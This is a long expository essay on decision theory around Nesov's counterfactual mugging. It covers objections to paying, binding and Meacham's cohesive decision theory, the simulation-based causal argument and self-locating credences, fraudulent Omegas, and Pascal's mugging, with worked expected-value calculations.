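One argument for paying is that a 50% chance of $10,000 is easily worth $100. Leong agreed that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. But refusers claim that this no longer matters, so repeating the point more forcefully doesn't answer them.

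He raised a similar problem for the appeal to precommitment. The agent did not precommit, so the payer has to explain why the agent should act as though it had. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as though it had committed to taking one box usually finds a million dollars there, but after tails in the mugging, an agent keeps its $100 by acting as though it had never committed to paying. If Omega can read the agent's disposition, refusing also shows that the agent was not committed.

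Advocates of one-boxing often argue that rational agents should win, even if they have to give up their usual way of reasoning. Leong turned this argument against paying. An agent that has seen tails can keep the money and be $100 better off than one that pays because of a theory about what might have happened. An experiment wouldn't settle which agent wins unless someone first decided whether to average over everyone who meets Omega or only over those who see tails. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* makes a similar complaint about the field in general, that people often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance.

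Some readers preferred to ask which decision theory they would program into an AI that others might copy or inspect. Leong thought this was a good point and conceded that the puzzle might be irrelevant to building AI. But someone could have set up a mugging before the AI existed, and he wanted to understand what a decision is even if the answer had no application.

Another suggested reason to pay is that the agent might care about its counterfactual selves. Leong asked why it should care about people who aren't real, and doubted that counterfactuals are part of the world rather than part of how we describe it. Even if they are real, it seems an agent could simply not care about them. This strongly challenges anyone who justifies paying by concern for counterfactual selves. It is less damaging to an advocate of UDT, who can imagine an agent that cares only about its own money. Before the toss,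 that agent would still want to be a payer, since the $10,000 would be its own.

Caring about the heads branch is also not enough to make an agent pay, unless it keeps some weight on heads after seeing tails. An agent that updates gives heads a probability of zero once it has seen tails, so it multiplies any gain to its self on heads by zero, even if it values that gain as highly as its own.

A last suggestion was to pay out of uncertainty about philosophy. Leong noted that even a 1 in 50 chance that the refuser's analysis is wrong would be enough. If an agent gives the payer's calculation a weight of 0.02 and the refuser's a weight of 0.98, paying has a value of

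0.02 × $4,950 − 0.98 × $100 = $1.

Leong accepted this as practical advice for someone who really meets Omega. But he had asked why the payer's calculation should be the right one, and this doesn't explain why.

The most developed answer Leong received was that decision theory is for thinking ahead. People discussing the mugging can consider both branches, and from their position the policy of paying has the higher expected value, so they should prefer ways of reasoning that lead their future selves to pay. Leong replied that he did not object to committing to pay in future muggings. He was asking about an agent that already faces one and has not considered it in advance.

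Each side then accused the other of assuming its conclusion. Leong said that the average favouring payers includes a branch the agent knows is not actual, so that average can't show that the branch matters. His respondent said that excluding the branch because the agent knows it is not actual assumes updateful reasoning. Both charges seem fair. Leong replied that most people begin by considering only the situation they are in, so anyone who wants them to consider more should supply the argument. He later found an argument that satisfied him in a symmetric version of the mugging, but still did not accept the reasons above.

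Leong also considered a version with higher stakes. Suppose that on tails Omega asks to cut off the agent's hand, and that on heads it would have saved the life of an agent willing to lose the hand. The expected-value argument for agreeing still holds if the agent values its life enough. Leong thought an argument from consistency might persuade someone to give up $100 but not to accept something like torture. His respondent compared the case to two people who would each risk great harm to save the other, when either could have been the one in danger. Leong answered that this would not persuade an agent that doesn't care about its counterfactual selves.

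### Is inability to bind oneself an excuse?

Philosophers had already debated whether it counts against a theory of choice that its followers would do better if they could commit themselves in advance. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003 draft, published in *Mind* in 2004) considers agents who make a series of reasonable choices and end in disaster.

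In one of their puzzles, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. The man accepts, since Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant. As he leaves Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell. He accepts this deal and every later one for the same reason, so he spends eternity in Hell.

Arntzenius and colleagues deny that the pattern of choices was irrational if each choice was rational. People make decisions one at a time, they argue, and a rule about whole patterns would give them no motive when they come to choose. If every choice is rational, decision theory gives no grounds for criticizing the person who makes them. They conclude that the man lacks a useful ability they call binding, the power to fix his future actions irrevocably. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) quotes them as writing that "certain situations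 exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind."

A refuser can use the same defence. Before the toss, she would have bound herself to pay if she could, but after tails she refuses. On this view, both choices are rational, and her average result is poor because she had no chance to bind herself.

Meacham generalises the defence into what he calls the Binding Principle, which says that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He notes that binding might mean having enough willpower to carry out any plan one makes, or having an extra option that leads straight to a plan's outcome. Only the extra option helps here, because a strong-willed follower of EDT or CDT still plans as her theory directs and so gets the same outcome as other followers. Nesov's refuser likewise isn't giving in to temptation after resolving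 to pay.

Meacham tests the principle on several cases. The one closest to the mugging is the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, in which followers of CDT and EDT both usually miss the million. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper used this case to defend CDT. Supporters of EDT ask followers of CDT why they aren't rich if they are so clever, and Gibbard and Harper showed that the same question applies to followers of EDT.

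The Binding Principle would undo this defence. Suppose the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. An EDT follower who can bind herself will commit to one box before she sees the contents, and will probably get the million. A CDT follower who can bind herself still can't cause a different forecast, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. So a principle intended to protect ordinary decision theory favours EDT over CDT.

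The transparent-box problem resembles the mugging in the same way as Parfit's hitchhiker does. But in those two problems, unlike in the mugging, the agent that gives up some money also receives the benefit.

In another case, from Arntzenius, a bettor bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win it. A follower of EDT prefers the Red Sox whichever announcement she hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She can expect to win one bet and lose nine, for a total loss of $7. A follower of CDT ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees every time and expects to gain $7.

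As in the mugging, a follower of EDT would do better to commit herself before hearing the announcement. But CDT handles this case well without any commitment, so here the choice between EDT and CDT does matter.

Meacham's other cases are less similar. In Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The first is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. She loses 10 units if she takes infinitely many pieces, but no single piece determines whether she does. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Eve would do better by binding herself to stop after some finite number. But her trouble comes from a series of choices, not from learning that a branch with a reward did not occur.

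The same is true of a traveller who knows that Death, an excellent predictor, is waiting for him in whichever of two cities he will choose. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so if he follows CDT he turns back. He has five hours before jackals come to eat him and either city is an hour away, so he wanders in the desert for four hours when he could have bound himself to one city and rested in a tavern.

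Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because an agent with an extra option faces a different problem, and doing well there does not excuse doing badly in the original one. He compares the principle to excusing CDT's trouble with Death on the ground that a traveller with a randomising device would have a 50% chance of survival if Death could not foresee the device's result. Omniscience would help the traveller too, but nobody thinks a theory escapes criticism because omniscient agents have no trouble with it.

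He does accept a weaker principle, that a theory isn't at fault for failing to avoid a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. But some theories can avoid the bad result without binding.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham's example is a rule under which an agent does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. He calls a function that assigns an available act to every possible decision problem a comprehensive strategy. The value of a strategy CS is

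CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

where w ranges over possible worlds, ic gives the agent's initial degrees of belief, and iu gives its initial utilities. The colon leaves room for either a causal or an evidential reading. Under cohesive decision theory, the agent finds a strategy with the highest value and performs the act that it assigns to the current problem. If the agent's initial beliefs give the two sides of Omega's coin equal odds, the best strategy includes paying on tails.

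The refuser will ask why it is reasonable for an agent to act on its initial beliefs when it has better ones. Meacham thinks this complaint is hard to state without circularity. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, the complaint assumes that the standard theory is correct. If it means following cohesive decision theory, an agent that does so is reasonable. Meacham would judge the theories by their verdicts across many cases. He also notes that the agent still uses what it has learned, since its current beliefs help determine which decision problem it faces and therefore which act the strategy assigns.

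This answer protects Meacham's cohesive decision theory from a quick refutation, but it also lets the refuser judge the theory by its verdicts in particular cases. If she finds it obvious that nobody should give away $100 for nothing, she can count the mugging against the theory. Meacham himself lists one-boxing with transparent boxes among its counterintuitive consequences.

He mentions another case that doesn't involve predictors. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go, even though she will probably drink. Under ordinary decision theory she should stay at home. An agent that follows the first half of an ideal plan can do worse than one that takes its own likely behaviour into account.

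It is also unclear which beliefs count as initial. Meacham thinks using the first beliefs an agent happened to have would be arbitrary. He prefers the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence, and also considers those of an ideal subject in its situation. In a second version of the theory, the agent uses its current utilities and averages over what it thinks its initial beliefs might have been. Meacham does not claim that any version is correct. He allows that ordinary decision theory may still be the most plausible overall, but says its failures in these cases should count against it.

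### Schwarz's criticism of choosing by disposition

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares list Meacham's proposal among the earlier ideas related to FDT. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz groups Meacham's proposal and FDT with Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, because in all three the agent chooses acts by asking which dispositions serve agents well.

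Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind itself and then carry out its plan without deciding again. Disposition-based theorists go further and hold that an agent can deliberately choose the act that a well-placed commitment would have produced. Schwarz doubts that such dispositions are better in general, because their value depends on the problems an agent meets.

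Schwarz imagines a problem called Newcomb's Revenge. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 only if a demon found that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge problem. An agent disposed to take one box in the original problem then gets $1,000, while an agent disposed to take two gets $1,001,000. Someone who doesn't know which problem she is more likely to meet therefore can't tell which disposition will serve her better. If the demon is unfair to reward two-boxers, he sees no reason to consider the original predictor fairer for rewarding one-boxers.

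A reader of Schwarz's blog replied that ordinary life is full of problems like Newcomb's. People often decide whether to trust us by judging what we would do, and they reward those who would not take advantage of them. The reader added that demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that these examples may oversimplify what people want. People care about each other, about their integrity and reputation, and about doing the right thing, so they can have reason to cooperate without adopting FDT.

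This answer lets a refuser return a favour or keep a promise because she values doing so. In Nesov's puzzle, the dollar amounts already stand for everything the agent values. If she would feel ashamed to refuse, the payoffs have to include that shame, and the question is then whether she should pay when refusing is still better by $100.

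## Paying because you might be the predictor's simulation

A follower of CDT refuses to pay because she is sure that the coin landed tails. But if Omega predicts by simulation, her certainty may be unjustified. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega runs a detailed simulation of her in which it tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for $100. If she can't tell whether she is real or simulated, then when she hears the request she might be the real agent after tails or the simulation after heads.

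Paying has different effects in the two cases. If she is the real agent, she loses $100. If she is the simulation, the $100 is not real money, and by paying she causes Omega to give the real agent $10,000. Let s be her credence, or degree of belief, that she is the simulation. As long as she cares about the real agent's money, paying has an expected value of

s × $10,000 − (1 − s) × $100.

This is positive when s is above 1/101, or just under 1%.

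The agent pays because hearing the request no longer proves that the coin landed tails. She has not become updateless, since she still considers only the causal effects of her act and takes account of everything she has observed.

People first used this argument to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, cite Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal for it, among others. If a CDT agent thinks she is equally likely to be the real agent or the predictor's simulation, then taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put in the $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of costing her $1,000, for an expected gain of $499,500.

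### How many copies hear the request

If Omega simulates the agent only on heads, exactly one copy of her hears the request whichever way the coin lands. Hearing it is no evidence about the coin, so the probability s that she is the simulation is one half. Paying then has an expected value of $4,950, the same as the policy of paying has before the coin toss.

Now suppose Omega runs the simulation on every visit, before it looks at the coin. On tails, both the simulation and the real agent hear the request, but the simulation's answer has no effect because Omega uses the prediction only on heads. The agent could be the simulation on heads, the simulation on tails, or the real agent on tails, so she needs a rule for dividing her credence among the three.

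Philosophers debate such rules mostly through a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, a "halfer" gives heads a probability of one half, because Beauty was certain to wake at least once. A "thirder" gives heads a probability of one third, because a third of the expected wakings follow heads.

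In the mugging, a thirder gives each of the three positions a credence of 1/3. A halfer gives 1/2 to being the simulation on heads and 1/4 to each of the positions on tails. For a follower of CDT, paying is then worth

thirder: 1/3 × $10,000 − 1/3 × $100 = $3,300;

halfer: 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/4 × $100 = $4,975.

With Nesov's stakes, a thirder and a halfer who follow CDT both pay. If Omega offers only $80 on heads, the policy of paying loses $10 on average. The thirder then refuses, but the halfer still pays, because the expected gain (half of $80) is more than the expected loss (a quarter of $100).

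The result is different for followers of EDT, so this is not a general argument for thirding. They treat paying as evidence that every copy pays, so even the simulation on tails counts the real agent's $100 as a loss. Each kind of agent pays if the reward on heads exceeds the amount in the table.

| | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT | $100 | $50 |
| Follows EDT | $200 | $100 |

Judged by the prior probabilities, paying is the better policy when the reward is above $100. CDT gives this answer when the agent is a thirder, and EDT gives it when she is a halfer. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies general versions of these pairings in games where a player can forget what has happened. One of its solution concepts combines EDT with "generalised double halfing", and the other uses "generalised thirding",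 the rule that Cooper and colleagues combine with CDT.

The right credence depends on the agent's decision theory, which is a little suspicious. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that there is no rationally compelling way to assign purely self-locating credences, which are roughly credences about where one is in a world whose other facts are settled. She thinks that, for practical purposes, such credences encode the agent's goals. If so, an agent who adopts thirding because it leads to good policies has not found an independent reason to pay. Adlam's criticism seems to have less force when Omega simulates only on heads, because the agent's credence that she is the simulation is then just her credence that the coin landed heads.

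### When CDT can recover the best policy

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends. In their framework, an agent chooses a policy, which may involve randomising, and a dependence function describes how the behaviour of other things, such as predictors or twins, depends on that policy. They look for self-locating beliefs that make the ex ante best policy ratifiable for a follower of CDT, meaning that an agent who expects to follow the policy has no reason to depart from it.

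The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that thirding is enough if the only things that depend on the agent's policy are exact copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to looser kinds of dependence. They can rewrite some dependence functions exactly as the output of a fixed number of simulations, and can approximate any continuous one this way as closely as they like. The best policies for the approximations converge on the best policies for the original problem.

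If the dependence function is also differentiable, meaning roughly that it has no jumps or sharp corners, they don't need explicit simulations. Under a rule they call generalised generalised thirding, the agent gives some credence to being the predictor's prediction, and how much depends on how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in her policy. They prove that a policy is then ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise its ex ante expected utility, a condition the best policy always meets.

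The mugging falls within the scope of this theorem. If the agent pays with probability p and Omega runs one simulation on heads, her expected gain ex ante is

0.5 × $10,000 × p − 0.5 × $100 × p = $4,950 × p.

This rises steadily with p, so paying with certainty is the only ratifiable policy. An Omega that is right with probability q also has a differentiable dependence function. In that case, paying is the only ratifiable policy when q is above 0.505, the threshold the prior gives.

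However, the theorem allows bad policies to be ratifiable too. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea must cooperate with or betray a twin who reasons much as she does. The twin chooses twice, with no memory of the first choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. But always betraying is also ratifiable, and so is the worst policy, which is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36.

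Something similar can happen in the mugging. Suppose that on heads Omega runs two simulations and pays the $10,000 only if both hand over the money. An agent that expects to pay has good reason to do so, but one that expects to refuse will reason that if she is one of the simulations, the other will refuse anyway and her payment will achieve nothing, while if she is real she will lose $100. So she refuses, and her policy has an expected value of $0 instead of $4,950. An updateless agent avoids this outcome by comparing the two policies directly.

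Cooper and colleagues also show that without their conditions the best policy may not be ratifiable. In one case, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, poisoned wine is worth −100, and not drinking is worth 0. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects never to drink can conclude that the wine is safe, and then she wants to drink it. Thinking that she might be the prediction doesn't help her, because if the real agent never drinks, it makes no difference whether the wine is poisoned.

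They prove that no reasonable self-locating beliefs can make the best policy ratifiable in this case. By "reasonable", they mean that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, treats her own act as making that copy's act more likely, and gives no credence to situations that could not arise under her policy. The difficulty arises because the predictor's behaviour changes abruptly when the probability of drinking rises above zero, which makes the dependence function discontinuous.

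The other condition is that copies must randomise independently. Suppose an agent can buy one of two boxes for $1. A predictor has simulated her and put $3 in the box that the simulation did not take, or in one at random if the simulation took neither. If the agent and the simulation can't randomise independently, any box she buys will be empty, so her best policy is to take neither. But if she expects to take neither, she thinks each box has a 50% chance of containing the $3, so she wants to buy one.

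These two failures show that a follower of CDT can't always match an updateless agent by changing her beliefs about which copy she is, though neither failure occurs in Nesov's mugging.

### An Omega that doesn't simulate

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov says only that Omega can "compute the counterfactual truth", not that it runs simulations. Omega might instead examine the agent's program and prove that she would pay, or infer this from her character. In either case, nobody would hear the request if the coin landed heads, so s would be zero and a follower of CDT would refuse.

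The simulation argument also conflicts with two of Nesov's stipulations. Omega is completely honest, and it tells the agent that the coin landed tails and that her choice will change nothing else in reality. If she is the simulation, both statements are false, because the coin landed heads and her choice determines whether the real agent receives $10,000. An advocate can reply that Omega has to include these statements to simulate the same request. This seems right, but it means that Omega deceives its simulations. An agent who knows this can't treat Omega's word as proof of tails, whereas Nesov's agent is supposed to know how the coin landed. So the argument seems to solve a similar problem in which the agent is less certain about the coin.

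An agent who is unsure how Omega works may still have reason to pay. Suppose that, before taking the request into account, she assigns probability m to Omega simulating her if the coin lands heads, and the rest to Omega inferring her choice without a simulation. Once she hears the request, her credence that she is the simulation is m ÷ (1 + m), which exceeds 1/101 when m is above 1%.

A small suspicion is therefore enough with Nesov's stakes, but not when the reward is closer to the cost. If Omega offered $150 on heads, a follower of CDT would pay only if m were above two thirds. The policy of paying would have an expected value of $25 under the prior whatever method Omega used, as long as its predictions were accurate, so an updateless agent, unlike a follower of CDT, can ignore how Omega works.

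Cooper and colleagues suggest that even if Omega's prediction is not a simulation, the agent should perhaps treat it as an exact copy of herself, because it is certain to act as she does. This would restore the causal case for paying. But if the prediction is a written proof about her, it is hard to see how it could be hearing a request for $100.

Their rule also doesn't fully determine the credences. In the mugging, the agent could give a credence of 1/2 to being the prediction, or a credence of 3/4 if she also takes her payment to change the prediction by only a third as much. She pays either way. This freedom is harmless if the credences are a device for calculating the best policy, but it makes them look less like beliefs about who she is.

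### A simulation that doesn't think as the agent does

Even if Omega runs a simulation, the agent may be able to tell that she isn't it. She might be certain that she is conscious and believe that no computer model could be. She would then conclude that she is the real agent, that the coin landed tails, and that paying would only cost her $100.

If Omega's model is accurate, though, it will follow the same steps, conclude that it is conscious and real, and refuse. Because both refuse, the agent's policy is worth $0, even though her reasoning is correct and only the model is mistaken. A follower of CDT can accept this result. Someone who thinks that any sufficiently accurate simulation of a mind is conscious would reject the agent's first step and could still use the simulation argument.

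Omega might be able to use a cruder model, one that predicts whether the agent would pay without reproducing her memories or most of her thoughts. If nothing in the model resembles her hearing the request and deciding what to do, she can't be the model, and the causal argument fails. The updateless argument requires only that the model predicts her choice correctly.

### A simulation that doesn't care about the real agent

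The last assumption is that the simulation wants the real agent to have the $10,000. The simulation will not receive the money itself, and Omega may switch it off as soon as it answers. If the agent cares only about the individual making the decision, paying gains her nothing if she is the simulation and costs her $100 if she is real. If s is one half, the expected value of paying is −$50.

She doesn't need to care very much. If she values each dollar the real agent receives at a fraction c of a dollar of her own, paying is better when

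0.5 × c × $10,000 > 0.5 × $100,

which holds when c is above one cent in the dollar. An agent whose goal is that a particular person should be rich, whoever is doing the deciding, has a c of 1.

Leong asked why an agent should care about counterfactual selves who are not real. The simulation argument is a partial answer, because if the agent is the simulation, the person who receives the money exists and the agent's own existence is in question. But the agent might still not care about that person, and nothing in CDT requires her to care.

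The updateless argument doesn't depend on the simulation's goals in this way, because before the toss even a selfish agent would want to be someone who pays.

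## Why an agent who had not heard of the predictor may distrust the offer

One commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* claimed to be Omega, repeated Nesov's story about the coin, and asked every reader for $100. One reader replied only, "I don't believe you." Another replied that the offer still came with no reason to believe it.

Nesov's agent hears almost the same speech. She also knows that Omega is honest, but Nesov doesn't explain how she knows. If she had never heard of Omega before the request, she seems to have only Omega's word for it, and anyone who wants $100 can say the same words. Someone could therefore think that she should pay an Omega she trusts but refuse this one.

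### What the agent has to believe

The expected gain of $4,950 depends on several claims about Omega, and some are harder to believe than others.

The agent has to believe that Omega can predict her. This is probably the easiest claim to accept, because Omega needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. One commenter thought that plenty of ordinary people could manage this after a conversation with her. Another pointed out that if the agent is a computer program, anyone with its source code and enough computing power could work out what it will do.

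She also has to believe that Omega is honest, and in particular that it would have given her $10,000 on heads. Evidence that Omega predicts well is not evidence that it would have paid, because a good predictor can still be dishonest.

The coin has to be fair, and Omega's decision to play must not have depended on how it would land. These conditions are separate. A being that can predict a person can presumably predict a coin, and one commenter, assuming that Omega wants more money rather than less, asked why it would ever toss a coin that was going to land heads. Suppose Omega always visits when it foresees tails, but visits with probability h when it foresees heads. The policy of paying is then worth

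0.5 × h × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000h − $50,

which is positive only when h is above 1%. If h is zero, payers lose $100 whenever Omega comes and nobody ever collects a reward. Such an Omega could truthfully report that the coin was fair and landed tails. But it could not truthfully add that it would have paid the agent on heads, because on heads it would have stayed away. Omega's honesty therefore has to extend to its reasons for visiting.

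Another commenter doubted that Omega was trying to win money, since in Newcomb's problem it leaves people boxes containing a million dollars. That is a fair guess about Omega as the stories describe it, but it doesn't help an agent who is trying to work out whether she has met Omega.

### Why one meeting cannot verify the offer

A fraud pretending to be Omega can say the coin landed tails every time, so he never has to pay $10,000 or admit the fraud. The agent who hears his request sees exactly what she would see if a genuine Omega had asked after tails, and she will never see the payment that Omega says it would have made after heads.

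The agent may never find out whether she was told the truth about what would have happened on heads. Most swindles come to light eventually. If a stranger borrows $100 and promises to return it tomorrow, the lender will know by tomorrow night whether he was honest. But here the coin landed tails, so the agent would receive nothing whether or not the claim was true.

Proof that the coin landed tails would not help much either. A fraud could toss a fair coin all day, film every toss, and approach someone only after tails. The film would be genuine, but his offer would be equivalent to one from an Omega with an h of zero.

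### Frauds who always say tails

A simple model shows how much trust an agent needs before paying becomes a good policy. Suppose genuine Omegas visit agents like her at rate g, and frauds who always claim tails visit at rate f. A payer gains $4,950 on average from each genuine Omega and loses $100 to each fraud. The policy of paying therefore gains

$4,950g − $100f,

which is positive as long as there are fewer than 49.5 frauds for each genuine Omega.

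The agent can restate this as a credence that the being in front of her is genuine. Half the genuine Omegas toss heads and never ask for money, while all the frauds ask. Given that someone has asked, the probability that the asker is genuine is

(g ÷ 2) ÷ (g ÷ 2 + f) = g ÷ (g + 2f).

If there are 49.5 frauds for each genuine Omega, an agent who is asked to pay should have a credence of exactly 1% that the offer is genuine. Paying is a good policy when that credence is above 1%, which is the $100 cost divided by the $10,000 reward. On the payer's view, she can be 98% sure that she is talking to a swindler and still have reason to pay.

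Omega's accuracy makes little difference. If genuine Omegas predict correctly with probability q, the credence she needs is 1% ÷ (2q − 1), which is 1.25% for an Omega that is right 90% of the time and 5% for one that is right 60% of the time.

An updateful agent who is sure she isn't a simulation refuses however likely she thinks it is that Omega is genuine, because paying costs her $100 whether the asker is a fraud or a genuine Omega whose coin landed tails. Trust therefore affects the decision only for someone who would pay a genuine Omega. Many people who say they would refuse may simply suspect a swindle. To find out whether they share this agent's view of decision theory, one would have to ask what they would do if they were certain that Omega was genuine.

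A credence of 1% may be hard to reach, because swindlers are common and nobody has met an Omega. The request is also suspicious. One commenter asked what use an all-powerful being would have for $100, whereas a swindler has an obvious use for it. Suppose there are 10,000 frauds for each genuine Omega. The agent's credence on hearing the request is then about 0.005%, and paying everyone who asks loses an average of $995,050 for each genuine Omega that visits.

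She can do better with a more selective policy, such as "pay if the asker passes a certain test". If every genuine Omega would pass but only 1 fraud in 1,000 would, then for each genuine Omega she meets 10 frauds who pass the test. Her credence that an asker who has passed is genuine is 1 in 21, or almost 5%, and the policy gains $3,950 for each genuine Omega. An updateless agent can therefore use evidence about trustworthiness by making her policy depend on it.

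### Larger promises and Pascal's mugging

If Omega promises a reward of R dollars instead of $10,000, the credence the agent needs to justify paying is $100 ÷ R. For $1 million it is 0.01%, and for $1 billion it is 1 in 10 million. A fraud can promise any sum, because he never pays. If the agent tells him that she gives his story one chance in a million, he can reply that the prize on heads was $200 million. Unless her credence falls as the promised reward rises, a large enough promise will always get her to pay.

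This resembles Pascal's mugging. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Yudkowsky named the problem in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, and Bostrom (2009) rewrote it as a short dialogue under the same title.

Bostrom's mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a larger sum the next day. The wallet holds 10 livres. Pascal thinks there may be 1 chance in 1,000 that he would get 100 livres back, so the mugger offers 20,000. Pascal answers that he finds this promise much less credible than the smaller one, and doubts that the mugger has that much money.

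The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal any finite amount of utility. Before naming an amount, he asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however generous. Pascal puts this at one in 10 quadrillion. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger now promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is

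(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days,

and he hands over the wallet. He went wrong, if he did, by accepting a single credence for every promise the mugger might make. That deprived him of his earlier defence, that larger promises are less believable.

The result depends on Pascal's utility having no upper limit and on his considering 2,000 happy days twice as good as 1,000. If his utility had a ceiling, the mugger would eventually have nothing more to offer. The result doesn't depend on the strange mathematics of infinity, because every quantity in the story is finite.

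Yudkowsky's mugger claims that our world is a computer simulation. He demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside the simulation to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. One arrow means exponentiation, and each additional arrow means repeating the previous operation. The number 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is too large for any comparison to help.

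Yudkowsky considers a mind that uses Solomonoff induction, a formal method for setting priors that roughly halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. The mugger's story needs a long program, because the program has to specify the outside world and the mugger's link to it. But adding another arrow to the number of victims takes very few bits. If it took 10, the probability would fall by a factor of about 1,000, while the number of victims would grow by a vastly larger factor. A prior based on simplicity alone therefore falls much too slowly to protect the agent.

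Yudkowsky would rather have doubted his grasp of rationality than paid the mugger, but he couldn't say which rule he was following by refusing. He worried that an AI would do the calculation instead of laughing and walking away as a person would.

Bostrom's Pascal updates on what he observes, but he still pays his mugger because he hopes to receive the reward tomorrow. A fraud posing as Omega would get nothing from him, because the fraud claims only that he would have given a reward if the coin had landed the other way, and Pascal now gives that outcome no weight. An updateless agent is exposed to both muggings.

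A policy of refusing blackmail doesn't protect her from the fraud either, because counterfactual mugging, despite its name, is an offer and not a threat. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* makes the same distinction between the two versions of Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, so someone who has committed to ignoring all threats can refuse him, but Bostrom's mugger offers a trade that would benefit both sides.

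### Believing larger promises less

The natural defence is to believe larger promises less, but the agent's credence has to fall fast enough. Suppose she gives 0.1% credence to an asker who promises $10,000, and so refuses, and that her credence falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sum. At $1 million her credence is 0.01%, which is just enough for her to pay, and she also pays if the promised sum is any larger. To be safe whatever a fraud promises, she must at least halve her credence each time the promised reward doubles.

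Ordinary experience suggests that an offer becomes somewhat less credible as the sum grows. In *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) quotes Pascal's doubts about the 20,000 livres and finds it interesting that Bostrom's mugger doesn't object to them. A stranger in an alley is unlikely to have that much money. This reasoning applies less well to a being with unlimited powers. If Omega could produce $1 million from nothing, it isn't obviously a thousand times harder to believe that it could produce $1 billion.

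The agent may also distrust the offer because of the asker's motives. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post argued that even a mugger who had such powers would gain by exaggerating them, and that the victim learns nothing from a number too large to check. Another replied that a mugger who could carry out such an enormous threat would have no need to exaggerate, and that even a very small chance of facing such a mugger would outweigh the five dollars. Both points seem right, so the agent has a reason to lower her credence but cannot be sure she has lowered it enough.

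The first commenter also warned that anyone could control a person who lets tiny probabilities decide what she does, and that people would find out about her. This warning is particularly relevant to a payer because she chooses by policy. If she is known to pay whenever someone mentions $1 billion, frauds will learn to mention $1 billion, and f will rise for the very sum at which she had thought it safe to pay. But this reasoning applies to human swindlers, and is little help in setting her credence in stranger beings that don't care what she is known for.

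Several proposals would change the prior. Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computing time or memory, which would make a simulation of 3↑↑↑↑3 people extremely improbable. He called this a hack that solves the problem, and asked whether it was true. A universe with real galaxies requires far more computation than one with points of light on a painted backdrop, so an agent with this prior might have to conclude that the galaxies are painted.

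Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging* credits the economist Robin Hanson with another proposal, the "leverage penalty". If a hypothesis implies that one person can decide the fate of a vast number of others, the penalty lowers its prior roughly in proportion to that number, on the grounds that very few people in such a world could be in that position. According to the article, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might lead an agent to dismiss such hypotheses even when they are probable enough to take seriously. It is also unclear whether the penalty would apply to Omega's offer, since the reward goes to the agent herself rather than to many others.

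An agent could instead disregard any probability below some cut-off. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) suggests that there might be a principled reason to do so, because very small probabilities may violate an assumption behind expected utility theory, but says that the choice of cut-off remains somewhat arbitrary. A cut-off also does not stop more modest frauds. If the agent ignores probabilities below one in a million but thinks there is a two-in-a-million chance that an asker will keep his promise, he can still get $100 from her by promising a little more than $50 million. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who does not rely on magic. He asks for a pint of beer and appeals to the very small but realistic chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's long-term future.

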